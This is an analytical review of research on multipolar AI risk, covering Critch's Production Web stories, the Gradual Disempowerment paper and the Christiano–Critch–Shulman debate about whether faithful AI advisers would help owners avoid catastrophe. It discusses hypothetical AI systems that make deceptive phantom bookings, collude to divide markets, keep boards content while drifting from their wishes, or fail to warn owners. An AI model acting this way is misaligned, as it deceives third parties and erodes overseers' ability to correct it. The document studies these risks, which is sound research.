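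*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly specified AI objective as a case of the principal-agent problem that economists study. The training reward corresponds to the worker's bonus. A developer that trains a purchasing agent hard on price and delivery times should expect it to neglect whatever the score leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that this distortion does not depend on the worker's dislike of risk, so it can also arise in AI systems, which do not worry about an uncertain income as workers do.

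They also noted that in the limiting case where the agent already has the same objective as the principal, the best contract has no performance pay and there is no distortion to correct. A perfectly faithful manager is this kind of agent. The multitask model therefore helps explain why faithful systems are hard to produce and why an overseer who can see more is so valuable, but it does not explain how ten faithful managers reach −7.

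Better oversight can still help with a coordination gap by making agreements checkable. A penalty just above 2 is enough to stop firms from dropping the checks only if every breach is detected. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 8, which a firm might be unable to pay or a court unwilling to impose. Logs that outsiders can read and trust would raise the detection rate, so a smaller penalty would be enough. But the firms would have to open those logs to one another or to a common inspector, which a reviewer who answers only to her own firm cannot arrange.

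*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco on which three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people fail to get dinner while tables stand empty. The paper presents this as a failure in which every system did its job, but a good reviewer of a single system might well forbid phantom bookings because they deceive restaurants. The ten-firm example is more difficult for individual oversight because no manager deceives anyone.

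In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of case, in which AI agents selling the same goods divide up the market without being told to. They argue that each agent faithfully pursues its assigned goal and that auditing the agents one at a time would miss the pattern. Customers lose, but the selling firms' owners gain and so have no reason to want the pattern broken, whereas all the owners in the ten-firm example would welcome a way out.

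### The case for leaving decisions separate

Separate decisions don't always go wrong like this, or market economies would work far worse than they do. The strongest theoretical reason to expect market economies to work is the first welfare theorem, which gives conditions under which good decisions by each party add up to a good overall result. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, states it for an economy in competitive equilibrium, where every household buys what it likes best among what it can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, all of them take the same prices as given, and supply equals demand. If there is also a market for everything that matters to anyone, the result is Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

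The proof starts from the assumption that another arrangement would benefit at least one household and harm none. At current prices, the household that benefits could not have afforded its new bundle of goods, or it would have bought that bundle already. The other households' new bundles cannot be cheaper than their old ones, or those households could have spent the difference on something they liked better. The new bundles together therefore cost more than all households' combined income. But all income comes from resources and profits, and firms are already producing whatever is worth most at these prices. The economy could not produce the new bundles, so the better arrangement does not exist.

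Nobody in this economy oversees the whole or knows more than the prices and their own affairs. Faithful AI managers would fit the theorem's assumptions better than human managers do, since they would not shirk or favour their friends. For ordinary goods with competitive prices, the theorem is therefore a serious argument that overseeing each system is enough. If the overseas castings are cheaper because the foundry uses less labour and energy, forty agents that switch to it save real resources, and nobody has to coordinate them.

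The condition that fails in the ten-firm example is the one Arrow calls the universality of markets. It requires that a household's well-being depend only on what it buys, and that what a firm can produce not depend on other people's decisions. The owners of the ten firms care whether people can still follow and correct the industry, but they do not buy this from anyone, and every other firm's decision affects how much of it they get.

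Arrow showed that economists can restore the theorem in theory by treating each party's effect on each other party as a separate good with its own price. Ten firms that each affect the nine others would need 90 such goods. A firm that dropped its checks would gain 3, but it would have to pay nine other groups of owners 1 each and bear its own loss of 1. The total cost of 10 would exceed the gain, so the firm would keep its checks.

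He also explained why such markets seldom exist. A seller has to be able to withhold a good from people who do not pay, but nobody can keep an industry understandable only to the owners who pay. Each of the 90 goods would also have one buyer and one seller, so there would be no competition to set its price. Finally, most transactions that concern the distant future have no market today, so an owner can't buy an assurance that people will still be able to correct the industry in 2045.

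Even with every market in place, the theorem would guarantee only Pareto efficiency, which is less than many people want from an economy. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto-efficient, because any change would make that person worse off. Arrow recalled Vilfredo Pareto's own warning that the result gives no reason to accept a market's outcome unless people also accept how the market distributes income. If AI did nearly all the work, people with nothing to sell but their labour could be destitute in a Pareto-efficient economy.

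### Could the firms bargain their way out?

When a market is missing, the people affected can still solve the problem if they are able to make a deal. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) illustrates this with a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that $3 by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more to him than the crops it destroys. So if bargaining costs nothing, the number of cattle is the same under either law, and the law affects only who pays whom.

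Economists later turned this into the Coase theorem, though they still disagree about how to state it. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) gives a version he considers logically valid: if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase regarded the argument as a useful fiction and spent about two-thirds of his article on the costs of coordination.

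When one of the ten firms drops its checks, its owners gain 2 and the owners of the other nine lose 9 in total, so the nine could pay it to keep the checks and still be better off. If all ten can bargain at no cost, they agree to keep the checks and each moves from −7 to 0. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless conclude that bargaining fails among their automating firms, because each would break any voluntary agreement. The conclusions differ because Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser can rely on a contract, whereas nothing enforces an agreement among the automating firms.

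Real bargaining is costly, even when courts enforce the result. Coase listed the steps: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract and inspecting to make sure everyone complies. Faithful AI agents could plausibly make most of these much cheaper. Inspection is the hardest to make cheaper, because each firm has to know what managers at the other firms are doing, and those firms may have trade secrets to protect.

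A firm may also prefer to stay out of the deal. If the other nine agree to keep their checks, a firm that has not signed can act fast and get 2 instead of the 0 it would get by signing. The nine can respond with a contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed. A firm that refuses then brings everyone back to −7, so it signs. This works for ten identical firms but is less reliable with thousands, because one stubborn or mistaken refusal keeps the contract from taking effect and new firms keep arriving. Unequal firms may also hold out for a larger share. Arrow gives the example of a developer who needs many small plots of land for one project. Each owner can demand the whole profit for the last missing plot, and the parties may never agree.

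Bargaining also requires the law to have settled who holds the relevant rights, as Coase insisted, and no law settles who owns an industry's openness to human correction. The people affected must also be present and able to pay. In Medema's full statement, the final use of resources is independent of who held the rights only if, among other things, wealth does not limit how people can express what they value. A machinist who has lost her job may care as much about the foundry as any shareholder, but she cannot offer forty firms enough money to keep it open, and the apprentices it would have trained in ten years cannot make any offer.

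## How could an economy drift away from human needs while every system serves its owner?

The managers in the ten-firm example choose only once. In a real economy, firms would face that kind of choice repeatedly, and each round would change the terms of the next. Two accounts follow this process over years, one by Critch in 2021 and the other by six researchers, including his ARCHES co-author David Krueger, in 2025. In both, people lose control of an economy while it is still growing.

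### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

On 31 March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. A RAAP is a process that tends to produce the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

Critch illustrates a robust, agent-agnostic process with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the walkers can swap places, with whoever is in front choosing the way and the others following. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave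 the group. He suspected that some dangerous economic processes are similar. In that case, aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop them, and might be harder than changing the conditions all the companies respond to.

A robust process probably has a control loop, which corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. The straggler's wish to eat with friends does this among the walkers, and competitive pressure does it among firms. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers, and then either copies those rivals or shrinks. Critch did not think all such processes were bad. He endorsed a proposal for private regulators to compete to supply ways to control AI risks, because that competition would tend to protect people.

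### The Production Web

The post's main story is the Production Web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of language. Software companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that make little use of it fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes includes the chief executive's job.

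The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. The group eventually includes companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, so it no longer needs outside suppliers. Most of its workers leave with generous retirement packages, and the public buys its goods at very low prices.

Governments lose track of how the companies work. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors no longer have a trail of payments to follow. The courts are little help because American antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, their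 sites are too well defended and too necessary to close. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, eventually run out.

Critch told the story four times, with different agents carrying out the steps.

| Version | How automation starts | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software takes over management | Firms leave the banks for digital currencies |
| 1b | Software takes over engineering, and management follows | Little; the later events are the same |
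| 1c | As in 1a | Banks automate as well, and regulators demand detailed reports |
| 1d | Automated trading organisations appear and multiply | The change takes months, with gifts of houses and food along the way |

Version 1c is the most informative about regulation because governments in it do respond, by requiring companies to explain how their spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and these countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too or lose influence. In version 1d, a currency company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to build organisations that make deals without human managers. There are five of these organisations after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and by the end of the year they are building 100,000 free houses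 a day, and few people see any reason to object.

In all four versions, automation increases, human control decreases and people eventually die out. Competition rewards faster production whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether the banks adapt or lose their customers. The comparison clarifies what a RAAP is, but it can't show that a real economy contains one, because Critch chose all four endings. To test for robustness, researchers would have to change the participants in a real or simulated market and see whether the result stayed the same.

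The strength of the loop also depends on how much speed helps a firm grow. Suppose careful firms hold 90% of an industry and grow by 4% a year, while fast firms hold the other 10% and grow by 10% a year. If no firm ever changes its practices, the fast firms hold about 25% after 20 years and 51% after 40, which leaves people decades to respond. The change could take only a few years if careful firms copied their rivals to keep their customers, as they do in Critch's stories.

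*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of risks from AI to whole societies, retells the Production Web in four steps. First, AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it. Second, competition leads institutions to hand over control by automating their own work and preferring to deal with other automated firms. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow down, or by how much. Fourth, once the companies can supply one another, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Critch and Russell compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and so must protect the trees.

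The trap is worse in the Production Web than in the ten-firm example because firms prefer automated partners. In the ten-firm example, a firm gained the same amount by dropping its checks no matter how many others had dropped theirs. In the Production Web, a firm that waits for human approval delays the firms it deals with. As more firms automate, more of its partners will move their business to other firms, so keeping its checks will cost it more each year.

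Critch's post applies the same idea to war. In the "flash war", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and retaliate with full force if they detect an attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In another version, people retaliate under public standing orders, and the result is the same because both countries still deter threats with threats. This is a weaker case against individual oversight, since the war starts when a detector fails to work as its own government wanted. Critch accepted that more reliable detectors would lower the risk.

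### How boards give up their checks

Critch's original Production Web story does not show that well-overseen systems can cause a disaster, because nobody has established that the companies' true objectives match what the owners want. Those objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned early on for productive business practices. Several commenters called this ordinary misalignment. In a reply to Christiano, Critch described a mechanism that does not depend on such an obvious flaw.

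At first, the automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the directors' corrections keep its decisions closer to their wishes. Then the board decides that the meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, and tells the chief executive to make more decisions without meeting. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their chief executives reach an agreement to stop. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors.

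Individual oversight stops helping at this step. A reviewer would find that the chief executive had followed a clear instruction and that the directors had considered the risk. She would therefore have no grounds to object, even on the more generous reading of "well overseen", on which a system serves its principal's considered interests. The oversight had been working, but the board chose to reduce it because of what other companies were doing, and better information about its own system would not remove that reason.

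Dropping the meetings matters because no real system is likely to match its board's wishes perfectly, and small chances of error add up, as in Critch's calculation about a million operations. If the board would approve of 99.9% of the chief executive's decisions, and mistakes are independent of one another, a review after 100 decisions has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. That chance falls to about 37% after 1,000 decisions and almost zero after 10,000. Many mistakes would be trivial, but later decisions build on earlier ones, so a board that meets rarely may find a serious mistake only when it is hard to undo. The managers in the ten-firm example never made mistakes, so their owners avoided this second loss.

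In Critch's story, many such concessions have gradually made the machines serve human values less well by the time food and water run short. Companies have cooperated on simple aims such as producing more, but not on aims that are harder to state or that interfere with production. Christiano objected that a system that serves its board only while the board keeps checking is misaligned to begin with.

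Boards might also weaken their checks on management for reasons unrelated to rival firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a human chief executive with private access to AI advice. The executive then needs the directors' advice less and has less reason to share information with them. Firms respond by making boards less independent so that the executive will confide in them again. As a result, the board monitors less and the executive becomes harder to dismiss. Giving the board its own AI reduces some of the harm. This result is theoretical and concerns human executives, but it shows that a firm can have a sensible private reason to weaken the body that supervises its management.

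Some owners may have no regrets. In the same exchange with Christiano, Critch imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group forms that cares more about efficiency. The change is too slight for the leaders of A and B to negotiate over, but the group's automated companies eventually make A productive enough to threaten B. B then lets a similar group grow. The problem is that the members of these groups no longer share everyone else's aims. Reviewing the systems would not reveal this, because each group's technology is aligned with its own members.

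In a later essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to willingly accept an increasingly dehumanised economy and gain power by doing so. He put the chance of extinction from the initial development of artificial general intelligence at about 35%. He added a further 50% for the chance that humanity would gradually cede control afterwards and die out as a result, most likely beginning in the 2030s. In the 2021 comments, he had put the chance of a race between cultures ending in extinction this century at 10% or more. None of these figures came from a model, and the earlier and later estimates cover different events, so they are little more than a record of his growing alarm.

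### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, gives two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions have always needed people to take part. An employer that needs workers has to offer them something, and a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers can't ignore them entirely, even if nobody in charge cares about their welfare. The paper argues that AI weakens both kinds of influence by offering a competitive alternative to people in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship.

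Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending gives firms a reason to make what workers want. If machines do the work, people earn a smaller share of total income, and what they want has less effect on what the economy produces. This can happen even while people grow richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and households buy 70 of them. Years later it produces 1,000 units and households buy 100. People consume over 40% more, but their purchases now determine 10% of production instead of 70%.

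Culture has also depended on people, who make and pass on its stories, songs and beliefs. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to lose followers, which somewhat limits how harmful a popular belief can become. That limit may weaken when machines produce and spread much of culture. As Jedlička (2026) summarizes the paper in *Why do we need social singularity?*, an influx of AI-generated content changes how culture evolves and may exploit human weaknesses. Kulveit has since added that economists usually take people's wants as given, although culture largely forms them. People could therefore keep their money and still lose control over what they want to spend it on. He points out that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, often by people with almost no economic power, already influence political argument in the United States.

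Governments depend on taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a degree of public consent. A government that collected most of its revenue from automated companies and policed its cities with machines would depend on its citizens much less, though it might still hold elections. Kulveit compares the position citizens could end up in with that of the British king, who has almost no say in how the taxes that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in his name are spent. The comparison fits the outcome better than the process, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

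The paper also argues that losses of human influence in one area speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on politics, and looser rules then allow them to replace more workers. Cultural norms may shift to accept the change. Eventually, people can no longer recover their influence, even though no AI system has plotted to take it.

### Whom the systems are aligned with

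Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Duvenaud recorded in August 2025, wrote that people would lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had led a team at Anthropic, estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values would be destroyed by 2100.

Kulveit argues that AI systems will mostly be aligned with companies, states and other institutions, because these institutions develop and deploy most of them. The institutions are less well aligned with people than they appear to be, because part of what made them serve people was the need for human staff. In his view, if a government's systems are aligned with the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If the systems are aligned with a particular leader instead, the country moves towards personal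 dictatorship.

A tax office might replace 5,000 clerks with a system that assesses every return correctly. A reviewer who compared the assessments with the law would find that they had improved. But the clerks could also refuse an unlawful order or tell a newspaper about it. That safeguard is an unmeasured value, and the new system's log would not show that it was gone. The office has no competitors, so the loss does not depend on a race like the one between Critch's boards. It starts as a measurement gap and can become a coordination gap if citizens later notice the loss but can no longer act together to reverse it.

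The paper recommends developing AI representatives that are each aligned with a single citizen. Kulveit expects that giving one to every citizen would help a little, but he doubts it would be enough, because companies and states would have representatives too and could pay for far more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal representative might have no such chance against the best system the company could run. Copies of the company's system could also share information and pursue one plan, whereas millions of personal representatives would all have different aims.

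This reply is plausible but largely untested. Kulveit acknowledges that researchers lack a good theory of how bargains turn out between parties of unequal intelligence. His group began experiments on this but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money. A co-author was unsure even of the central claim, that faithful representatives might fail to solve collective problems in people's favour. He thought it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

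### Models and measurements so far

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an AI assistant that helps one person while another is present. It measures each person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions can affect what happens next. An assistant that serves its user can reduce the bystander's empowerment without any malicious intent, and measures based only on outcomes may miss the loss. The
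size of the loss depends on the assistant's behaviour as well as the surroundings, so a designer could reduce it. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that serving one principal can reduce other people's influence. However, the study concerns a shared space with a few occupants, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in an economy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the account as a flowchart. In it, more capable AI leads to wider use, which displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. The chart makes it easy to see where a government could intervene, for instance by ensuring that people's needs are met without wages. It assigns no probabilities to the steps, so it lays out the argument without testing it.

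*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that the influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. But the rate rose over the period studied, and users tended to give the worrying conversations higher ratings than others. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour it should want to prevent.

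Most of this comes from single systems failing to serve their own users, and better individual oversight could reduce it. The study connects it to the larger argument through a conjecture that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams work faster than people alone but express human values less faithfully, they may take over the most important economic and cultural work. The conversation data do not show whether this is happening.

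*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which a similar loss comes from the cost of checking work. AI agents can produce much more than people can verify, so output that meets measurable targets may still fail to give people what they intended. The result is a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output is high but the real benefit to people collapses. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. These agents are failing the people they work for, so the model resembles Christiano's stories more than the faithful tax system.

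However, the model connects that problem to gradual disempowerment. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and in the model the apprenticeships that give them this experience can collapse. Some of the young machinists learning to make castings at the foundry would later have become the people who could tell a good casting from a bad one. If forty firms' agents close the foundry, each firm's own oversight may be worse in ten years as a result. One remedy in the model is to rebuild the missing experience through practice with AI simulations.

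### What people would notice first

The two accounts make different assumptions about alignment. Critch's automated chief executives start out well aligned with their boards, though not perfectly, and become less so as the boards reduce their checks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, systems could remain perfectly aligned with the institutions that own them while those institutions lose their reasons to serve people. Better alignment with owners would therefore slow the process Critch describes, at least until a board faced a choice like the one the ten firms faced. It might speed up the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because an institution would replace its staff sooner if it could rely on the machines.

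The two accounts also differ on what people lose first. In the Production Web, people first lose their understanding of the companies and their power to correct them. They then lose things that are hard to write into a contract; Critch's example is good relationships with their children. Food, water and air run out only at the end. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people first lose bargaining power, meaning workers' ability to withhold their labour and citizens' ability to withhold their cooperation. Material comfort could outlast it by many years. In both accounts, the usual measures of prosperity would not fall when these losses began and might well improve.

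If Critch is right, early signs would include boards reviewing fewer decisions, automated firms trading more with one another, and audits explaining less. On the other account, wages would make up a smaller share of income, governments would rely less on taxing them, and AI would produce more of what people read and watch. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* notes that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning that interest into political influence for their own local reasons. But Critch and Russell point out that oil and tobacco companies did the same, so lobbying alone does not distinguish AI from earlier industries.

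Most of the other signs are ambiguous too. Wages would also fall as a share of income if people owned the machines and chose to work less, and a board might review fewer decisions because its system had proved reliable. In Critch and Russell's version of the Production Web, people can hardly tell when the companies stop being helpful. People would learn more by trying to reverse these changes. If a board restored its monthly reviews and lost its main customers within a year, or a government could not close one dangerous automated plant without cutting off a city's food, people would know that they had lost some control, however prosperous they were.

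People might also resist long before then. Jedlička objects that the account of gradual disempowerment includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and omits the conflict and collective action that large social changes usually provoke. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks whether people could respond to such problems as they emerge, and argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might increase people's effective control.

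## Would faithful AI advisers see the danger and help their owners stop it?

Davidson's hope that people could deal with such problems as they emerge is much more plausible if AI systems are faithful. Every board, shareholder and government would then have a very capable adviser with no reason to hide bad news. Most of the case for relying on these advisers dates from 2021, when several researchers challenged *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in its comments. Critch answered the three main challengers: Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman (who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI) and Vanessa Kosoy (a mathematician who works on alignment).

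### What a faithful company would do

Kosoy did not see why the Production Web called for a new kind of alignment research, because she thought the companies' software was plainly not aligned with its owners. Critch asked whether she was inferring this from the bad ending or could name a particular decision that a faithful system would not have made.

Christiano agreed that a faithful company would automate fully, trade with the fastest partners and produce as efficiently as any other. But he argued that its profits would belong to its shareholders, who could spend them on whatever they needed. In the story, the machines keep their factories supplied with electricity while people run out of oxygen. Christiano could not see why faithful systems would put less effort into securing oxygen than electricity. He also asked why the automated chief executive would not explain to its board where things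 were heading, since the outcome would be a disaster for everyone the company served.

Another commenter's partial answer was that companies try to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. Suppose a new plant would add $10 million to a company's value but do $30 million of damage to water that its shareholders drink. A system aligned with the share price would build the plant even though one aligned with the shareholders would not. Good oversight of each system could correct this if the overseer knew whose interests counted, but it could not correct the same damage to people who owned no shares.

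### Almost faithful, a million times over

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as all-or-nothing, whereas Critch saw it as a matter of degree. He thought it unsafe to treat numbers very close to 1 as exactly 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

This is the chance that a system makes a million decisions without a mistake if it gets each one right with probability 0.9999 and its mistakes are independent. On average it would make 100 mistakes. Real mistakes may not be independent, because copies of one system share its flaws. At the extreme, there might be a 99.99% chance that the system has no flaw and makes no mistakes, and a 0.01% chance that it gets all million decisions wrong.

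The danger also depends on how bad the mistakes are. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe over the million decisions varies as follows.

| Share of mistakes that are catastrophic | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The figure of 0.9999 is therefore alarming only if a fair share of mistakes are severe and nobody can undo them. Critch considered whether a system whose goals were close enough to its owner's wishes would keep getting closer, perhaps by helping the owner correct it. He doubted that this would work for more than a narrow range of systems, and thought it would depend partly on what other parties were bargaining for.

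Christiano was happy to speak of degrees of alignment, but he denied that the automated chief executive was anywhere near 1. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. He expected existing training methods to produce such a system if alignment research made no progress. He compared the system to someone who takes your belongings and gives them back only if you check every day.

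A third commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of check. On this view, the system was only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed, if a small team could fix it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description was better if the fix took a large part of the effort that had gone into training the system.

Christiano has the stronger argument about the end of the scenario, because a system that knows its owners are running out of air and does not warn them is not 99.99% faithful. Critch is more convincing about the beginning, when a board accepts slightly worse decisions to keep its customers after its AI system has explained the drawbacks.

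Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether alignment research would improve the systems that companies use. Critch thought companies would release a system once its reliability reached some threshold, so better research would mainly bring the release forward. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. For example, a company might release a system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 10. If research raised reliability from 4 to 6, the company could release a slower but more reliable system, with a speed of 4 instead of 6. If the company instead required only a reliability of 5, the research would let it release a system sooner, but that system's reliability would still be 5.

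Christiano pointed out that companies in the Production Web accept less dependable systems because they are more capable, which fits his own model better. Critch answered that he had meant companies would meet a minimum standard but not try hard to exceed it. He expected that standard to give each customer an advantage over its rivals but not to keep the whole economy safe for people. They agreed to leave the question open, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence about companies' plans.

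### What it costs to keep human values

A faithful system could still lose to a competitor that spends nothing on people. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of its income, while an owner who cares about people reinvests only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share would have fallen by about half.

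The loss is smaller than that if each owner's growth rate is proportional to its savings rate. The caring owner's resources then grow at 95/99 of the economy's rate, so when the economy grows 10,000-fold, they grow 10,000^(95/99)-fold, or about 6,900-fold. The owner keeps about 69% of its original share, which would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. It can also spend 5% of a much larger income on people.

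Christiano added that taxes usually move much more wealth than this from high savers to low savers. Countries with low taxes might grow richer relative to others, but he expected that to happen even more slowly, and war would redistribute wealth much faster than either. He concluded that the pressures in the Production Web were "too weak to do anything before the end of time" unless alignment itself proved hard.

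Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. He worried about the early period, when several powerful groups are developing AI at once and those that care only about power might quickly outcompete the rest. The savings example leaves this out, because the caring owner's rivals are no quicker or more productive than the owner. The owner loses more if protecting people also means waiting for human answers before each deal.

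| Caring owner's growth rate, as a share of the economy's | Fraction of its original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95/99 | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 1% |

The careful firms in the earlier example grew at 4% a year while their fast rivals grew at 10%, a far wider gap than in Christiano's calculation. His calculation therefore suits a system that its owner can trust without constant checks. An owner who has to keep checking is closer to the lower rows of the table, and better alignment would move that owner up. Critch accepted that cheaper and better alignment would make companies less tempted to give up control.

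Christiano asked why people who want only power would have the early advantage, when people who want humanity to flourish can invest just as hard for future influence. Critch answered that the latter would often find it easiest to copy the power-seekers' companies or buy into them, which would spread those companies' ways of working. He also drew on a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. The most production-minded parts of two rival cultures might then cooperate more easily than the two cultures as a whole.

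Christiano pointed out that copying explains how an advantage spreads, but not why the power-seekers had one to begin with. In his example, an American widget maker that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them at a good price, and selling them would also benefit the United States. He saw no reason for competition to favour firms that helped one another at their countries' expense. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. He feared that the parts of companies best at such deals would be those chosen for speed and simplicity, and that they would care less about people. But two faithful systems could make the same deal. Critch's argument is weakest here, because he gave no concrete example of a profitable deal that ruthless firms could make but faithful ones could not.

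### What warned governments could do

Shulman also considered the governments that have power over companies. In 2021 the United States had an economy of more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion with its NATO allies and Japan. China's was more than $14 trillion, and he put the world economy at over $130 trillion. On these figures the two blocs produced about 42% of the world's output. Their real share was probably higher, because his world total seems to adjust for price differences between countries while the other figures do not. AI and computing were even more concentrated than overall output.

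These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued that AI advisers that would not blatantly lie would tell these powers' leaders that an unregulated race could kill them and everyone else. The advisers would also help a government detect and stop an AI company that tried to overthrow it. A handful of governments could force an international slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He thought leaders would treat the danger more like nuclear war than like climate change, because their own lives would be at stake.

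The ten-firm example shows why having fewer decision-makers helps. Suppose the firms belong to two blocs of five, and each bloc decides as one. If a bloc's five firms all act fast, they gain 5 × 3 = 15. But each fast firm also takes 1 from the owners of every firm in the bloc, so the bloc loses 5 × 5 = 25. Acting fast leaves the bloc 10 worse off whatever the other bloc does, so both blocs keep their checks without a treaty.

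Shulman's argument is even stronger if the danger is obvious and total. If any one firm rushing ahead were certain to kill everyone, an honest warning would be enough to stop even ten separate owners, because each would lose more than it could gain. Owners would go ahead despite the warning only if each added a little to a shared danger and bore a small part of the harm it caused.

Even with two blocs, both may still act fast. If speed also brings a military advantage, and the gain to each firm rises from 3 to 6, a bloc gains 30 by acting fast and loses 25. Both blocs then act fast, and every firm's owners end up with 6 − 10 = −4. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. Critch was less confident. He thought a race between cultures was more likely to cause extinction than a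 takeover of the world by a single system, and he put the chance of such a takeover at about 3% at most.

Another weakness, which Shulman acknowledged, is that his argument would fail if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly concludes, after a long discussion with readers, that people could survive several superintelligent systems if only a few governments controlled them.

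### Could the advisers be wrong, or ignored?

A commenter replied to Shulman with a new version of Critch's flash war. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly faithful but poor at bargaining. Each system sincerely persuades its government that threats of automatic retaliation are the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe. Something triggers the retaliation, starting a war that moves too fast for people to intervene, although nobody has lied or knowingly taken a huge risk.

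Shulman found it implausible that governments would irreversibly hand so much power to such incompetent systems, because an AI capable enough to run a war should be able to forecast one. The commenter was less sure. Leaders might assume that a system that outperforms people at many tasks is also better at this one, and pressure from rivals might cut short the tests that would show otherwise. Governments have trusted overconfident military staffs before. Even leaders who could take back control might not dare to in the middle of a war.

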